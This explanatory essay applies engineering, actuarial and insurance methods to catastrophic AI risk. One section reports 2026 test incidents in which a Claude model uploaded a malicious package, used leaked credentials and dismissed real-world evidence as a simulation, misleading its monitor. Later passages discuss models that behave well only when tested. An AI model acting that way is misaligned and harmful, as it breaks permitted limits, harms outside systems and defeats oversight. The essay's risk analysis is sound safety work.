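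The system also has to stay similar enough for old results to apply, which is hard for software that changes every month. Finally, people need time to make the correction before the next failure. There were six weeks in which to warn TWA's pilots, but nobody did. Asbestos allowed no quick correction. Illness usually followed exposure by decades, so people who had already breathed in the fibres would have kept falling ill long after a complete ban.

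### Records kept by survivors

The historical record is biased when a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 islands each had a 5% chance every year of an eruption that killed everyone there, people would remain on about six of them after 100 years. A historian on any of those six would find no such eruption in the record and, using the 3/*n* rule, would put the yearly risk below 3%, when it is 5%. The rule fails on so few of the 1,000 islands that it stays within its stated error rate, but those are the only islands where anyone is left to use it.

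Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the *anthropic shadow* in 2010. Philosophers dispute whether survivors should raise their estimates because of it or treat their survival as weak evidence. In either case, survivors can look for evidence that would exist whether or not they had survived. The islanders could study smaller eruptions or visit the empty islands. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed the observers.

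## Applying these methods to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

We cannot observe civilisations that built advanced AI and were destroyed by it, whereas islanders could learn about eruptions by visiting islands that eruptions had emptied. Any probability for such a catastrophe therefore rests heavily on judgement, even if we calculate it with a formula from engineers or actuaries. Several of their practices for surviving surprises are more useful than the formulas because they don't require a probability estimate.

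### Toby Ord's figures

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human aims, and 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen.

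Ord reached the 1 in 10 by putting the chance that people would build AI more intelligent than humanity within the century at about even, and the chance that they would then lose control of their future at about 1 in 5. The 1 in 30 is not based on any such calculation. Ord pointed out that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in his book, and that people have not slowed in discovering new ones. Like Kirk's defence of the ENID loading, this is a good argument against an estimate of zero, but it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 300.

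In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. He said that he had usually rounded his figures to the nearest factor of ten and that none had moved far. He saw changes in both directions for AI, as large companies had begun to race each other but governments had started to take the danger seriously. He gave no new figure for unforeseen risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the caveat that the original numbers were only meant to show "the right order of magnitude".

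Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 13.5%, so his 3.3% for unforeseen risks is about a quarter of the risk from those four. Benjamin and colleagues inferred much higher margin ratios, from 1 to 9, for new spacecraft and reactors. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because NASA's analysts add up accident sequences, whereas Ord judged the whole danger from unaligned AI at once, including ways it could happen that nobody has described. Multiplying his 10% for AI by a margin ratio would count those undescribed dangers twice. His 3.3% covers every human invention, so it isn't an estimate of unforeseen danger from AI either.

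### Borrowing a margin ratio

An assessor needs a list of risks to apply a margin ratio to. Suppose one assessor lists three AI catastrophes and gives each a probability for this century: 0.9% for losing control of AI agents, 0.8% for an engineered disease made with AI's help, and 0.3% for a war that AI systems set off. The total is 2%. The table applies the ratios to this list and to a more worried assessor's list, which totals 15%.

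| Margin ratio | Total ÷ listed risk | Total if the list comes to 2% | Total if the list comes to 15%, by multiplying | Total if the list comes to 15%, by compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% | 45% | 39% |
| 4 | 5 | 10% | 75% | 56% |
| 9 | 10 | 20% | 150% | 80% |

Multiplying is a shortcut that works only for small probabilities, and at 15% it can give the impossible answer of 150%. The last column instead uses

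total = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

where *p* is the listed risk and *k* is the number in the second column. With *k* = 10, the world has to survive ten independent dangers, each as large as the whole list. The chance of surviving them all is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of catastrophe. For the 2% list the same formula gives 18%, close to the 20% from multiplying.

The borrowed ratio affects the total estimate far more than anything the assessor knows about AI. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 raises the first assessor's total estimate from 4% to 20%. If the ratio stayed at 1, new research would have to raise the listed risk from 2% to 10% to have the same effect.

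The assessor also has to pick the ratio by judging how hurried the developers are and whether they put safety first. Someone who trusts the AI companies will choose 1 or 2, and someone who thinks they are racing recklessly will choose 9. The probability of catastrophe each assessor calculates therefore reflects their opinion of the companies.

Benjamin and colleagues warned against applying their ratios to limited assessments, and this one is very limited. The assessor's 0.9% estimate for losing control isn't based on failure rates and may be much too high. A margin ratio can't correct an overestimate, because it can only raise the total.

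### Borrowing a completeness factor

Everett and Dezfuli's completeness factor is the share of the total risk that an assessment has found. It gives the same answers as the margin ratio. If the listed risks add up to 2%, a factor of 0.2 implies a total risk of 10%, as a margin ratio of 4 did.

The factor does make it easier to be honest about the uncertainty. Suppose the assessor thinks the list is equally likely to cover a tenth, a fifth or half of the danger. The total is then 20%, 10% or 4%, and the average is 11.3%. Averaging the three factors first would give 0.27 and a total of only 7.5%, which is too low because the low factors raise the total by more than the high ones reduce it.

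Everett and Dezfuli preferred to start from the total risk, estimated from the record of similar systems. If the total is 10% and the listed risk is 2%, their formula puts the unlisted and underrated risk at (0.10 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 8.2%. For AI, the estimate of the total would depend on what the forecaster counts as similar. One might use earlier technologies that people feared would end the world, none of which has, while another might use the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species.

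If the first forecaster settles on 1% and the second on 40%, the formula gives about −1% and 39%. A probability can't be negative, so either the comparison is wrong or the listed scenarios are less likely than the assessor thought. The first class also has the islanders' problem, because if a technology had ended the world, nobody would be left to record it. Advanced AI has no close predecessor that could settle the matter, the way older rockets can for a new rocket.

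### Counting new kinds of AI incident

The Good-Turing estimate at least uses data about AI. Suppose a database holds 1,000 incident reports, and 60 of them describe a kind of failure that appears in no other report. The next report then has about a 6% chance of describing a new kind of failure, so the next 1,000 reports should include up to about 60 new kinds.

To get a probability of catastrophe, the assessor must also decide what share of new kinds of failure would be catastrophic. If the share is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe among those 60 is about 6%, and if it is 1 in a million, 0.006%. The database contains no evidence for choosing between these shares.

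Even the first 6% depends on people sorting incidents consistently, reporting unfamiliar ones as readily as familiar ones, and continuing to use similar systems in similar ways. The last assumption is the weakest, because developers release new models every few months. A falling rate of new kinds of incident would be good news about the current models, and a sudden rise after a release would be a reason to slow down, though neither would give an estimate of existential risk.

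### The 2026 test incidents: unlisted or underrated?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A partner company had built the tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

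In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence that the internet was real clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when that evidence was unambiguous.

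Anthropic identified two faults: reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models, so it concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. They had, however, changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, so by its account the hazard was known but underrated.

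However, the particular sequence of events was unlisted, as it was at Three Mile Island. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. The incident therefore involved both an underrated tendency and an unlisted sequence, which call for different responses. An underrated tendency is a reason to assume larger consequences from every fault already on the list, while an unlisted sequence is a reason to search for other untested combinations. Anthropic has some interest in describing the incident as an underrated tendency, which is more reassuring because a familiar fault suggests a familiar remedy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

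The incidents also show that a raw frequency can be a poor guide to future risk. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious as these four, a rate of about one in 120 million. But in a simulated exercise of the same type, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was low because the circumstances rarely arose. If they become common, as they might when companies give agents longer and harder tasks, the historical rate will be useless for predicting future incidents.

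A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor as well as the model. Without the reasoning, it would have flagged about 50%. Using monitors that rely on different evidence would help, just as backup pumps are more useful if one flood can't stop them all.

### Where feedback works for AI

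AI meets the conditions for failure feedback much better for small failures than for a global catastrophe.

| Condition | Small AI failures | A global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Many trials | Millions of uses | No past cases |
| Somebody survives to learn | Nearly always | Perhaps nobody |
| Honest, detailed records | Developers hold them but publish few | Only warning signs |
| Systems stay similar | For a few months | The dangerous system may be a new one |
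| Time to correct | Usually | Possibly none |

Small failures may resemble the early stages of large ones. If a catastrophe would begin with an agent ignoring limits or misleading its monitors, developers can find and fix those faults first. After the test incidents, Anthropic made the kind of corrections through which aviation improves. It added new tests, installed monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and tightened its rules for partners. It also found that it had been a mistake to remove some early alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training, which it had done partly because staff preferred the resulting model.

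Relying on small incidents for warning may fail with AI, because a more capable system might not make small mistakes first. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well until it has the means to do serious harm, and each fix might remove only the visible faults. Nobody knows how much of the danger is of this type, so a lack of small incidents should reassure people less about AI than it does about aircraft.

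### Safety margins in AI rules

AI regulation already uses safety margins. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and to include a *safety margin* when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, how accurate similar assessments have been, and safeguards that people get around. These developers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

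The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and sets no number, and METR (2025) repeats this wording in a sample framework for companies. Developers may also describe the probability and severity of harm in words such as "moderate", and nobody can check afterwards whether such a description was right. This is still an improvement, since developers had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

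Companies' own frameworks have sometimes been more specific. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the first version of its framework, in 2023, Anthropic planned to run new tests whenever *effective compute*, a measure of training effort adjusted for better algorithms, rose fourfold. It aimed to set a warning threshold that a model would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous ability. Like the aircraft factor of 1.5, the sixfold buffer was a reasonable judgement rather than a figure derived from measured failure rates.

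Developers could do better by basing their safety margins on past accuracy, which the code mentions. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 50% of the tasks in a test. As users found better prompts and tools after release, the scores of the company's last ten models rose by 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 percentage points. A margin of 8 points would have covered nine of the ten, so the company should act when a new model reaches 42%. This method, called reference-class forecasting, transfers well to AI because each release tests the margin again, but it covers only abilities that somebody has decided to measure.

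The code applies its margin to each *identified* risk, so an unlisted risk gets no margin, as with the warehouse firm's battery fires. The code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour to find such risks. Its chairs also wanted the AI Office to have a foresight unit. They warned, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that nobody at the office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development.

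A system-wide margin would go further. Following the approach in NASA's handbook, a regulator could limit the total risk to 1%, assume a margin ratio of 4 and require a developer to keep its calculated risk below 0.2%. Using a borrowed ratio this way is easier to defend than using it to estimate the total risk, because the ratio only has to be large enough. But a developer could meet the limit by listing fewer scenarios, so somebody else would have to write the list. In addition, no regulator yet has a method for calculating a probability like 0.2% reliably.

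Bank supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement after too many exceptions. An AI regulator could similarly require a wider margin, or more safeguards, from a developer whose tests had repeatedly missed serious faults. But a developer could keep its count low by not looking for faults. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept searching after disclosing the first three. A fair rule would impose heavier penalties for faults that outsiders discover than for those a company reports itself.

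### Limiting exposure and planning for consequences

AI developers can limit exposure without first measuring the danger, as pilots did by avoiding all volcanic ash. They can cut test systems off from the internet, release models to a few vetted users first, or keep agents away from power grids and weapons. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

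That is strong evidence for isolation and also for its weakness, because in each case the owners thought they had a barrier that was missing. Unlike ash, a capable agent may also look for gaps. Exposure limits also mean giving up more as AI becomes more useful, and one company's restraint does not bind its competitors. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing development, which would limit everyone's exposure at once. Governments could agree to this without estimating the risk, but they would have to think the risk large enough to justify the delay.

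Planning for consequences that many hazards share, such as a hospital losing its usual software for a month, carries over well to AI disasters that people survive. Such plans would help even in a country like Britain, whose national risk register has no entry for loss of control of AI. Planners should check that their emergency tools do not depend on the same few AI models as everything else. The plans offer little protection against an adversary that attacks many services at once and adapts to the response, and none against human extinction.

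### Incident reports and audits

Reporting is the most widely supported practice. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of outside audits before release. The survey measured opinion rather than results, but aviation's experience supports the same conclusion.

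American states have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law with the same limit takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

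These laws concentrate on severe incidents, but in aviation the minor ones supply most of the warnings. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database to which companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. They could report other incidents voluntarily, under protections like those for pilots. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws because they don't show attackers what to do. This argument is weaker for a report that explains how an agent escaped its test environment than for one about a chatbot that invented a medical code, so some details would have to stay confidential.

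An audit can reveal an overconfident argument about risk before an accident happens, which is useful when no loss record can settle how large the risk is. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Readers therefore should not have treated "very low" as established, although METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high.

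Auditors must be independent to be useful. CSIS criticizes Illinois for neither licensing its auditors nor setting standards for their independence. It recommends state-licensed verifiers, which Connecticut will try out from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. CSIS replies that a licence and a ban on owning shares in the audited company would prevent this conflict of interest. Those rules would help, but a verifier that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that reason by assigning the verifiers itself.

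### Compulsory insurance and a government insurer

Insurance can pay for damage from causes nobody foresaw, but only if people survive to receive the money and there is still an economy in which to spend it. No reserve, bond or guarantee can compensate anyone for extinction. These tools could help against that danger only by changing what developers do beforehand.

Ordinary liability gives AI developers too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, or 1% of the expected damage. Insurance would barely change this. CSIS reports that OpenAI has cover of roughly $300 million and that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer, while many general insurers are adding AI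 exclusions.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models, as in the nuclear industry. For losses too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $1 billion. The developer would pay before any harm occurred, and could reduce the fee by making its models safer. The government would spend some of the money on safety research, matching developers' contributions and adding more to projects with many contributors.

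Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If 40% of experts say that a risk exceeds 1%, but the experts predicted on average that only 20% would, that answer is more common than predicted, so those who gave it earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect the others to be honest do best by being honest too. To stop developers from giving low answers to reduce their own fees, the government could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

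This rewards honesty but can't supply knowledge that no expert has. The government would ask about named disasters, so an unlisted one would have no price. If honest experts put the chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and there would be no record of losses to check either estimate against. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and that participants might collude. He also notes that a government is no more able than a company to pay for an existential catastrophe. For that danger, his scheme is in effect a tax on risk and should be judged as one.

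Weil has proposed a different remedy, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller harms that resemble a possible catastrophe. If one of the test incidents had injured somebody, the developer might have had to pay for the injury and for the disaster the incident could have caused. This uses warning signs that have already occurred, but Trout objects that such signs may be hard to find, that juries would be guessing at the connection between the harm and the catastrophe, and that American courts might find the damages unconstitutional.

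Other proposals deal with disasters that people would survive. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The interest rate would reflect how investors judged the risk of that disaster, but not the risk of extinction, because no investor could collect on having predicted it. Another AI Frontiers essay proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. The estimates would show which policies a single event could trigger, although some critics doubt that anyone can price such complex risks.

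CSIS favours a staged federal backstop. It cites a July 2026 report by an insurance coalition that included the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The report outlined about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, then government cover for losses above both. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the same report described a severe event with about $100 billion of direct losses. The private layer and a $20 billion pool would together cover about a fifth of that. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which failures would qualify, to avoid another dispute like Merck's. But a precise definition would exclude unlisted failures, while a scheme based on a licensed activity, like the nuclear one, would cover most of them.

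The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a specialised market will grow as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, a federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee can lead developers to take fewer precautions as soon as Congress announces it, even if it never pays out. Congress would reduce this problem by charging developers in advance, as Pool Re charges its members, and by making each developer contribute to the cost of its competitors' disasters, as nuclear operators must.
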